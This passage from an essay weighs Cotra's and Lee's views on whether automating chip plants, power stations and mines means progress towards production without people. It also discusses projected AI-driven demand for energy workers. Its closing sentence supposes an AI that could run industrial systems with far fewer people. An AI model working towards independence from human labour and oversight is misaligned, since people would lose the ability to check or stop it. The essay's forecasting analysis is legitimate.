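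Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised machines would be evidence of progress towards production without people. Cotra would count any automation of chip plants, power stations or mines as progress, whatever the machines look like. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with companies hiring people for the rest as they expand the whole system. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Lee's point is good because a company that has automated 99% of a job may have little reason to pay to automate the last 1%, which is often the most expensive part.

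For now, AI is increasing demand for some human workers. The American energy industry will need 500,000 more workers by 2030 because of AI, according to *America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030* (Burleigh, 2026). This doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, since the total can rise while each AI system needs fewer people. If the number of AI systems grew tenfold and the number of workers they needed only doubled, each system would need a fifth as many. An AI willing to run fewer systems could then manage with far fewer people than the industry employed.
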